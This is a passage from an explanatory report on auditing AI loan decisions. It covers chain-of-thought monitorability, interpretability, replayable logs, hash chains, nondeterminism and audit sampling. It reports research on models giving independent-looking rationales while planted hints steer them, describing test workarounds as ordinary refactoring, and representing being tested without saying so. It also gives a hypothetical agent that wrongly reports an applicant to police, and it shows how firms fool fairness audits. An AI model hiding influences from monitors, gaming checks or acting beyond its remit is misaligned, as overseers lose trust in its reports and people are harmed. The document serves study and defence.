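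The lender can also check whether a stated reason predicts what the model does. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the input factors cited as decisive in the model's reasoning, then compares the new answer with the one the reasoning implies. If the model cited 8 months in work as the decisive problem, the lender changes the figure to 24 and runs the file again. A second refusal would cast doubt on the stated reason, while an approval would support it without ruling out other influences. The lender should run both versions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same file.

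Most tests treat the reasoning as a whole, but an auditor may rely on a single sentence of it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) raises this problem and compares how important individual steps appear with how much they matter to the model's output. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has reached its answer. If the model had already reached a refusal by the end of its second sentence, a sixth sentence carefully weighing the employer's letter would not have affected the applicant's case.

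### Results on 2026 models

OpenAI applied a broader set of tests to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Guan and colleagues had developed the tests the year before, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A second model, the monitor, reads Astra's reasoning and has to determine, for example, whether a planted hint influenced the answer. The score combines the share of influenced answers the monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears. If the two are multiplied, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. The method also filters out cases where the hint's effect is too small to distinguish from random variation.

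According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. The main cause was that Astra's reasoning was often short or empty, especially at the medium effort setting. Most of the gap disappeared when both models wrote at length.

Some of the gap remained in two tests even with long reasoning. In one of them, a test on health questions called Patient Opinion, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI describes as an independent-looking rationale. This is the most troubling result for a lender, because a reader would find nothing missing from the reasoning. However, Astra's final answers in the same test cited the planted information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An auditor should therefore compare the reasoning with the letter the applicant received,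 since either may mention an influence that the other omits.

Astra's wording sometimes made its reasoning harder to interpret. In a test with coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly, it tended to describe a workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate. The monitor also made mistakes, and some differences between the models disappeared when researchers read the cases themselves.

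### When written reasoning is still useful

The text still has some value as evidence despite these results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning is a valuable but fragile opportunity. Part of the argument is that transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the calculation. Models also often write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but further training could weaken that tendency.

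Later work supports the first part of the argument. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed that reasoning to perform well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The Astra tests showed the same advantage, so the reasoning still contained information that was missing from the actions and outputs.

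In the loan example, the value of the model's written reasoning as evidence depends on the task. Dividing €900 by €2,400 and comparing the result with a limit takes so few steps that a current model could probably do it without writing anything, so its written reasoning may not affect the decision. If the model has to group 300 bank transactions by creditor and add up the monthly payments, it probably needs its notes, and a mistake in them is likely to affect the decision. In both cases the lender can check the figures against the documents, and a wrong total is worth investigating even if the written reasoning is not a full account of the decision.

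*Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking the model follow-up questions and giving its new reasoning to the monitor makes problems easier to detect. A loan officer could likewise ask the model which sentence in the employer's letter led to the refusal. The reply is a post-hoc explanation, so it must be tested the same way, by changing the facts.

### Reasoning without words

A model that can carry out more steps internally needs to write less. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey expects that more of such models' thinking may happen where nobody can read it.

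A network's design can have the same effect. The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth and links it to the model's less readable reasoning. In general, a recurrent-depth model passes its internal values through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so it can do more computation without writing any text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, reports OpenAI's position that the technique is mostly or entirely unrelated to the decline in readability, but expresses doubt about it.

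The comparison at equal lengths does not settle the dispute. Most of the gap closes when Astra writes as much as its predecessor, which is consistent with OpenAI's position that brevity is the main problem. But Astra may write less because it can do more internally. The system card itself mentions a reduced "necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". Whatever the cause, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

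### Tracing a circuit

One alternative is to examine the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Because many concepts overlap in the same activations, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to one concept each, and for circuits, which are the connections through which some features produce others and eventually the output. A typical analysis has four steps:

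1. Train a replacement network to reproduce the original's internal calculations with a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. Label each feature by reading texts that activate it.
3. For one input, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph.
4. Suppress or change a feature in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

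nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, applies the first step to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the part that selects which earlier words matter, about 10 to 20 features are active for each word. Even this small model needed three types of replacement, for choosing the earlier words, for copying information from them and for processing the result.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace contained features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features were a real intermediate step.

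The same study shows why internal evidence can improve on written explanations. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, but its circuit had used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. The study also reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to interpret.

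### Training sparse networks

Developers can train a network with fewer connections instead of untangling a finished one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, published in November 2025. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. They then removed as many units as they could while keeping the network able to do a given task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

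One task was to close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. In tests, this circuit could do the task by itself, and removing it made the network fail. A reader can follow the calculation from start to finish, much as they can with the lender's three rules.

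Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. At a fixed size, greater sparsity made the circuits simpler but the network less capable. Larger networks reduced this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny for a language model. They also linked sparse networks to ordinary ones, so that changing a readable unit could alter the ordinary network, but they described that work as preliminary.

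Choosing a quotation mark is also much simpler than judging whether someone will repay a loan. For a decision based on a few columns of figures, a lender can use readable models that lose far less accuracy than sparse networks do. Sparse networks would be most valuable for reading letters and other free text, but nobody has yet built one that does this as well as a commercial language model.

### From internal features to the applicant's case

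Suppose a language model refuses the applicant after reading her employer's letter, and its developer traces the circuit behind the refusal. The resulting graph might show one feature for temporary contracts and another for foreign company names, both contributing to the refusal. If suppressing the second feature turned the refusal into an approval, this would be strong evidence that the company's name affected her case, even if the model's written reasoning never mentioned it. The strength of that evidence would still depend on whether the feature is labeled correctly and whether suppressing it disturbed anything else.

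A model can represent a concept without using it in a decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports training one model to describe activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions included users' gender and occupation where these could be inferred from the context. Such a finding would give a lender reason to test whether gender influences its model's decisions. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. When Anthropic used the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

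A model can also contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. Yang cites a 2026 study by Basu and colleagues that found a large gap between a model's internal representations and its outputs, and that adjusting the internal values did not reliably close it. Yang adds that the replacement networks used for detailed tracing are too large to run efficiently alongside a deployed model. A lender could therefore, at best, have a few disputed decisions traced.

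The largest research groups have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term programme to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

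The newer tools are meant to give partial answers. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It estimates how small changes in the activations at one layer affect the output, and averages this effect over many pieces of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that finds intermediate steps more reliably, mainly by discarding groups of activations that give poor results. The team asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting, so they fall far short of the evidence a court would need to decide a loan dispute.

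Lindsey's account of the new priorities is more encouraging for accident investigators, because Anthropic now uses these methods to investigate incidents in which its models took unwanted actions. Many of those investigations depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. Anthropic can examine its own models' activations, but a lender that uses a commercial model over the internet normally receives only text, so it cannot trace why the model refused the applicant unless the supplier agrees to do the tracing.

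## Keeping a record that can be replayed

A lender that uses a language model over the internet can store what it sent, what came back and what its own software did next, but not the model's internal calculations. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on logging from two international standards bodies, notes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The lender can reduce the guesswork by starting with a log field for each of the eight test questions it drew from the law.

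### One complete log entry

Suppose the applicant applies on 1 December 2026. A network reads her income from a payslip and her starting date from her employer's letter, and the software looks up her debt payments in a credit register. The third column gives each test question's number and subject. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file.

| Field | Entry for this applicant | Question | What the lender loses without it |
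|---|---|---|---|
| Number and times | Entry 48,213; received 1 December 2026, 10:14:07; referred 10:14:12 | 8 (other people) | It cannot find the other cases that a faulty version handled |
| Inputs and sources | Scans of payslip and letter; the register's reply of 10:14:09; a hash of each | 1 (facts) | It cannot tell a misread payslip from a forged one |
| Extracted facts | Income €2,400 (payslip); payments €900 (register); started work 1 April 2026 (letter) | 1 (facts) | A reading error looks like an error in the rules |
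| Model and prompt | Reader version 3.1; prompt version 7; random seed and other settings; server software and processor type | 7 (true explanation), 8 | If a replay differs, nobody can find the cause |
| Rules | Version 12, in force since 1 September 2026, with a link to the policy behind each rule | 2 (rules), 5 (why 12 months) | Nobody knows which limits applied that day |
| Steps | 900 ÷ 2,400 = 37.5%; 8 months; Rule 1 no, Rule 2 no, Rule 3 yes | 2, 3 (what would change it) | An auditor has to take the software's compliance on trust |
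| Software's outcome | Referral to a loan officer | 4 (who decided) | The refusal appears to be the software's |
| Human review | Officer 17 opened both scans on 2 December at 09:02 and refused at 09:21: "contract ends in March, no renewal offered" | 4 | Nobody can explain the refusal |
| Letter and objection | Copy of the letter of 3 December; no objection so far | 6 (objection), 7 | Nobody can compare the explanation with the decision |
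| Link | Hash of entry 48,212 | None directly | Later edits leave no sign |

The entry stores her starting date as well as the 8 months, because the number of months depends on the day somebody calculates it. It also records the rules' dates, because a genuine rule can be out of date. Rombach and colleagues list the same need in drug manufacturing, where a record should show whether a cited procedure was still current.

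The ISO/IEC draft is much more general. It suggests that an entry include a timestamp, its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a priority. The loan entry fits this scheme, but so would an entry containing only a timestamp and the word "refused".

### Running the decision again

The lender can replay the entry in two ways. In a partial replay, it gives the stored facts to version 12 of the rules and checks that they lead to Rule 3 again. Nothing in the rules is random, so a different result means that the record or the software is wrong. In a full replay, the lender also runs the stored scans through the network again. This tests whether version 3.1 reads €2,400 from that payslip, but a full replay can fail for more reasons.

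One is that the date and the outside data have changed. If an investigator reran her application in April 2027 with live data, the credit register might show payments of €840, and the software would count 12 months in work and approve the loan. That would be correct for the new facts but would not show how it reached its decision in December. The lender can prevent this by treating the date and every outside reply as inputs and storing them. This takes a few kilobytes per application and means the lender holds more personal data.

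The model may also have changed. A lender that runs the model itself can keep old versions in little storage, since a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. If a supplier runs the model, a contractual right to have old cases rerun lasts only as long as the supplier agrees to keep the old version. Once that version is gone, a partial replay still works and a person can compare the stored income with the payslip, but nobody can confirm that the model produced the reading in the log.

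### Random choices and rounding

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value, the seed, so recording the seed makes the choices repeatable as long as the probabilities stay the same. The lender can instead set the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable word. Both methods take almost no extra effort, although some commercial services don't let customers set a seed.

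A lender that picks its own seeds could try several and log the one that gave the result it wanted. To rule this out, it can calculate each seed from the entry number and a secret value, and publish a hash of the secret in advance.

Even so, the text may differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that recent work has challenged the assumption that temperature zero, a fixed seed and handling one request at a time guarantee consistent output. The underlying cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different results when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary. *Stochastic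 CHAOS* (2026) explains that such tiny differences usually don't change which word is most probable. They can when two words are almost tied, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this explanation incomplete, because the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch of requests. It relies on work by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The reading of the applicant's letter could therefore depend on how busy the service was at 10:14.

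In 2025 Horace He and colleagues asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size didn't affect the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. A test job that took 26 seconds with ordinary software took 55 seconds with their first version and 42 with an improved one.

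The hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number and type of processors and the batch size could shift a small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduces these differences, but it takes more memory and time and, according to the paper, has no theoretical guarantee.

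Near-ties should be rare for a clean payslip, and a lender may not need any of this. Differences on replay are also informative. If the network reads €2,400 nine times and €2,040 once, somebody should check the scan. *Stochastic CHAOS* opposes deterministic inference altogether, and its objection has some force here, because a system that always returns the same answer hides how close the alternative was. The lender could make the original decision repeatable and then rerun a disputed document with several other seeds.

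### Hash chains

A replay is worth little if somebody has edited the entry. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. With a starting value of 0 and the entries 41, 17 and 62:

1. 0 × 7 + 41 = 41, so the first hash is 41.
2. 41 × 7 + 17 = 304, so the second is 04.
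3. 4 × 7 + 62 = 90, so the third is 90.

If someone later changes the first entry to 42, the hashes become 42, 11 and 39. Anyone who wrote down the 90 can tell that something before it has changed. This toy version is easy to cheat, because a second change can bring the total back to 90. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

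The lender could still alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it, so somebody outside the lender has to hold a recent hash. The lender could send one to the supervisor every day. The company Surety instead published a hash in the *New York Times* every week, starting in 1995.

### Merkle trees

A chain is clumsy when one person wants to check one entry. Suppose the log has a million entries and the supervisor holds only the latest hash. To prove to the applicant that entry 48,213 is in the chain, the lender has to send her a hash for each of the 951,787 later entries, or about 30 megabytes. A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, makes the proof much shorter:

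1. Hash every entry.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair.
3. Repeat with the results until one hash, the root, is left.
4. Give the root to somebody outside the company.

With eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The applicant hashes her own entry, combines it with these three in turn and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

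Both structures protect only what the lender wrote. The tree will preserve a misreading of €2,400 as €2,040, and no proof will fail if the lender never logged an application. To help expose omissions, the lender can send each applicant a receipt with her entry number and hash when she applies, and she can later demand the matching proof. The lender can also make its software write the entry before it releases a decision, so that a full disk stops decisions instead of leaving gaps. The ISO/IEC draft requires the documentation to specify what happens when log memory runs out, but lets the company decide what that is.

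### NormCode and TRACE

*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for AI workflows in which the record follows from the design, whereas most logs are added to systems built for some other purpose. Each numbered step in a plan receives only the inputs that the plan passes to it. If step 1.2 condenses an employer's letter into a start date and a contract type, and step 1.3 receives only those two facts, the employer's name cannot directly influence step 1.3. An ordinary agent carries everything it has read from one step to the next, so a reader of its log cannot rule out such an influence.

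NormCode also separates steps that call a language model from steps that only move data, so an auditor who finds a wrong result can check the model calls first. The system saves its full state after each cycle, so an engineer can return to an earlier point, change one input and run a second branch. The log records what each step received, but not how a model used it.

NormCode often passes a pointer to a file instead of the file itself. A path such as "data/contract.pdf" doesn't identify the contents, so a lender should add a hash of the contents for audits. When somebody resumes a run after editing the plan, NormCode by default reruns the changed steps and keeps the stored results of the others. One decision can then combine results from two versions of the plan, so the log has to include the plan version for every step.

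The evidence for NormCode is thin. Guan and colleagues used it to run its own compiler, which is a plan of about 50 steps, and to add numbers of up to 150 digits with 100% accuracy. Ordinary Python code did the final arithmetic, so the accuracy shows mainly that the data reached the right steps. They have not yet compared NormCode with other frameworks. They estimate that a ten-line Python script becomes a 30-line plan, and they recommend NormCode for workflows with five or more calls to a model.

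*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) applies a similar idea to warehouse robots. For each decision, its TRACE framework records the objects detected, the sensors that detected them, the robot's estimates, the chosen action, the rejected alternatives and the reason. In one example, the robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 metres away and it estimated the collision risk at 0.70. The log also recorded that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

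In a simulation of 500 decisions, Temel reports that 98.1% could be reconstructed, meaning that the log contains an action, alternatives and a reason. Record-keeping added about 0.12 milliseconds to each decision, which is negligible for a robot that decides ten times a second. The 98.1% is less certain, because Temel also counts 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would make it 95.4%. Both figures depend heavily on failure rates that Temel chose. The simulation cut off the reason in 2% of cases, and in 2.5% it ran out of time to work out which conditions would have changed the choice. Temel counts both as shortfalls, so only about 95.5% of records would be complete even if nothing else went wrong. The much lower scores for LIME and SHAP are estimates, since Temel did not run either method. Temel acknowledges that no investigators have tried to use the records.

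### The international standard

The ISO/IEC draft 24970 went to a vote in November 2025. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. In July, a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still listed it as under development. DIN, the German standards institute, already lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but gives no publication date.

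A second draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), applies it to the EU's AI Act. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave lenders about six months before the Act's logging duties begin. Companies that follow the finished standard will be presumed to comply with the Act only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

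The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A lender could meet that definition and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular loan. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take far longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

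The international draft's logging requirements leave another gap for loans. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, says the draft requires logs to capture mainly error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times and component identifiers. A network that misreads a payslip produces no error code. The lender will therefore need its own list of fields, whatever the final text requires.

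American financial firms have even less guidance. At a July panel covered in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026), lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers said that the two main securities regulators have no retention rules specific to AI, but that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

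### Privacy and deletion

A complete entry also contains a lot of personal data about the applicant. A German payslip, for instance, shows church tax and so can reveal her religion, which the lender should not consider. Under the GDPR, organisations must hold no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it, and people have a right to erasure. That right has exceptions for data that the law requires the lender to keep or that it needs for legal claims, so the applicant could not have her entry erased the day after a refusal. When those reasons lapse, the lender has to delete the entry.

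Deleting an entry from a hash chain makes the chain look tampered with. A common solution has four steps:

1. Encrypt each applicant's documents and facts with a separate key.
2. Put only the hash of the encrypted data in the chain or tree.
3. Keep the keys somewhere else.
4. When the retention period ends, destroy her key and every copy of it.

The hashes still match, but nobody can read the data. The encryption also protects the hash. Without encryption, anyone could recover an income from its hash in a fraction of a second by hashing every whole number from 0 to 10,000 until one matches. Regulators may not accept making data unreadable as full deletion. France's data protection authority wrote in 2018, about blockchains, that such methods come close to erasure but are not strictly the same.

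A decision can't be replayed once the personal data behind it has been deleted. An auditor could still confirm that entry 48,213 existed and that nobody had altered it, but could no longer check the applicant's income against the payslip. The lender can keep the rules, prompts and model versions indefinitely, since they contain no personal data. It has to set a deletion date for everything else, and if it sets that date too early, it may destroy evidence it would need to defend itself.

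### The cost of volume

Storage is a minor expense for loan decisions. If each application's three scans and page of text take 1.5 megabytes, 100,000 applications a year take 150 gigabytes. Robots need far more. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, with each robot making ten decisions a second, so 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) in six months. Compression might cut this to between 2 and 5 petabytes, though Temel has not tested that at scale.

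Temel would keep full records of all decisions for 24 hours, then keep full records only of flagged decisions and summaries of the rest. This works when an accident is obvious at once. It would fail in a case like the applicant's, where a routine decision becomes important only when she objects weeks later.

Recording a network's internal activations would take a lot of storage, even for a lender. A model with 60 layers and about 8,000 values per layer produces roughly a megabyte of activations for each token, so a 10,000-token application would fill about 10 gigabytes. Keeping the model and the input takes far less storage, and the lender can recompute the activations for the few cases that somebody wants to trace. This is another reason to preserve old versions of the model.

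### A log that nobody reads

Suppose the lender uses an AI agent to investigate suspicious applications, and the agent wrongly reports an honest applicant for fraud through a police website. The log records the address of the website, the text of the report and the time. If nobody reads the log, the lender may not learn of the report until the police ask about it two months later. An engineer can then reconstruct the whole event, but the applicant will have been under suspicion for those two months.

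A rule that stops the agent, or alerts a person, before it submits a form to an outside website could prevent the report altogether, while better fields or a Merkle tree would not shorten the delay. The lender also needs alerts about its loan decisions, for example when refusals under Rule 1 double in a week or an officer refuses twenty referrals in ten minutes, and it has to name someone to answer them. These alerts catch only patterns that somebody anticipated. A network that misreads one payslip in fifty would probably trigger none of them, and the lender would find the errors only by checking entries against the documents.

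## Carrying out the audit and testing whether people can use the record

The lender will find such misreadings only if somebody compares log entries with the documents behind them. Suppose an outside auditor does this for the past year's 100,000 applications. The auditor defines a standard, obtains access and draws a sample. The auditor then replays each sampled decision, checks the facts against their sources and the rules against the law, and tests what happens when an input changes. Finally, the auditor reports the errors and sees that the lender corrects them. Guo and colleagues describe a similar sequence from 2020, with stages for scoping, mapping, collecting artifacts, testing and reflection.

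### Defining the standard

An auditor can call a decision wrong only by comparing it with a standard. For the lender, the standard might require that the software used the rules in force on the day, that it read every income to within €10 of the payslip, that the rules comply with the credit directive, and that wrongful refusals do not fall more heavily on one group than on another. The fairness requirement is the hardest to define, because "more heavily" has several meanings that can conflict.

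The auditor should choose the fairness measure, and the error rate that requires action, before seeing the results. Otherwise the lender can later argue for whichever measure it passes. A standard can also be too easy to meet. Guo and colleagues call it "audit washing" when an audit only confirms that a company has policies.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and activations, and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as code, training data and internal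 test results. Decision logs fit best in this last category. The table compares what the lender's auditor could learn in each case.

| Question | Outputs only | Logs and source documents | The rules or model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the system refuse this invented applicant? | Yes, if the lender answers honestly | Only if a similar case has occurred | Yes |
| Did the network misread a payslip in December? | No | Yes | Only with the stored scan |
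| Do men and women with the same finances get the same decisions? | For invented applicants | For real applicants, if their sex is known | For both, given suitable cases |
| Can anyone above 40% get a loan? | Can find an example but not rule one out | Past cases only | Proof for rules, rarely for a large network |
| Why did the network return 0.62? | Some evidence from changed inputs | What it received and wrote | Partial evidence from its internal values |
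| Why does the lender require 12 months in work? | No | Only if the log links to the policy | No |

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can test all possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning is biased. And because the auditor can't examine the parts separately, they can't tell whether a wrongful refusal came from the network that read the payslip or from the rules that used the figure.

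They give the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can collect conversations and look for signs of this. An auditor with access to the model's internal values can also test whether a classifier can use them to identify the user as conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently, provided the classifier is good enough to find the information.

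Companies worry that giving auditors wider access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through an interface that doesn't release the weights, or work in secure rooms on the company's premises. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and that financial auditors already work under confidentiality rules.

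*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because such access gives concrete evidence about the specific system and works for any kind of model. That minimum is reasonable, but the paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the company gives auditors the same answers it gives customers.

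### How a firm can show auditors a fairer model

Regulators usually have to announce an audit. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, describe how a dishonest firm can take advantage of the warning:

1. It recognizes the auditor's cases.
2. It runs its real model on them.
3. It changes as few answers as possible to bring the gap between groups within the permitted limit.
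4. It sends the auditor the altered answers and keeps using the real model for customers.

Suppose the auditor sends the lender 200 invented men and 200 invented women with the same finances. The real model approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women, and the auditor permits a gap of 5 percentage points. The lender can pass by changing 10 of the women's refusals to approvals. In general, the firm has to change at least

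(true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) prove this formula in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. They calculate that hiding one percentage point in a balanced audit of 400 cases requires changing two answers.

In tests on census employment data and celebrity photographs, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a firm could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. The firm needs no special software, because it can apply the standard methods for making a model fairer to the auditor's cases alone. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), an auditor who has only one official interface cannot detect manipulation that meets the fairness limit.

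Godinot and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory, which Reuters reported in 2025. Regulators search Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches then looked clean, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

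One defence is to compare the firm's answers with cases whose correct outcomes the auditor already knows. If the answers contain more mistakes than a good model would make, the firm has probably altered them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the reference cases must stay secret, because a firm that knows them can always find answers that look both fair and accurate. Even when the cases are secret, a firm can pass off some altered answers as ordinary errors. With audits of up to 5,000 cases, the fairness gap a firm could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings they plotted, the easy task of recognizing a smile. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so this defence would probably be weak against a lender.

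Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the sample instead. The lender first has to answer 2,000 cases, say, and commit itself to the answers. The auditor then reads 400 of them through private information retrieval, a form of encryption that prevents the lender from learning which ones. A few of the 400 are canaries, cases for which the auditor already knows the real model's answer, perhaps because a customer submitted them earlier. If the lender altered a fraction *f* of its answers, and fails to recognize each of *k* canaries with probability *q*, the auditor catches it with probability

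1 − (1 − *q* × *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With five canaries and *q* = 0.8, a lender that alters two answers in an ordinary audit of 400 has a 2% chance of being caught. If the lender can't see which 400 of the 2,000 cases count, it needs a safety margin, because a random 400 may look less fair than the full set. By the paper's formula, altering 220 answers is enough to hide the same one-point gap 95% of the time, but it raises the chance of being caught to about 37%. A lender that calculated more carefully, or accepted a higher risk of failing, could alter fewer.

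Other proposals let an auditor check that a firm is using the model it declared. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model in advance. The auditor poses as an ordinary user, identifies itself only after receiving an answer, and then demands proof that the model was run as claimed. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a bank's credit scores come from its approved model, which the auditor can check without seeing the model. Neither proof shows that the model is fair.

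If a lender keeps a protected log, it is simpler to sample its real decisions. The lender has already sent those applicants their letters and given its supervisor the hashes, so it cannot secretly make the decisions fairer for the audit.

### Drawing the sample

If the auditor picks 300 of the 100,000 entries at random and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because if 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. The exact limit *p* solves (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, which gives 0.99%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions with no errors. If the auditor finds one error among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

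An error rate just below 1% would still mean almost 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and they might all affect similar people. Suppose the network makes mistakes with one hospital chain's payslips, and 200 of the 500 applicants who work there get a wrong decision. That is 40% of the chain's applicants but only 0.2% of all applicants. A random sample of 300 has a 55% chance (0.998<sup>300</sup>) of containing none of these errors. Even if the sample contains one, the auditor may not realize that it is part of a pattern.

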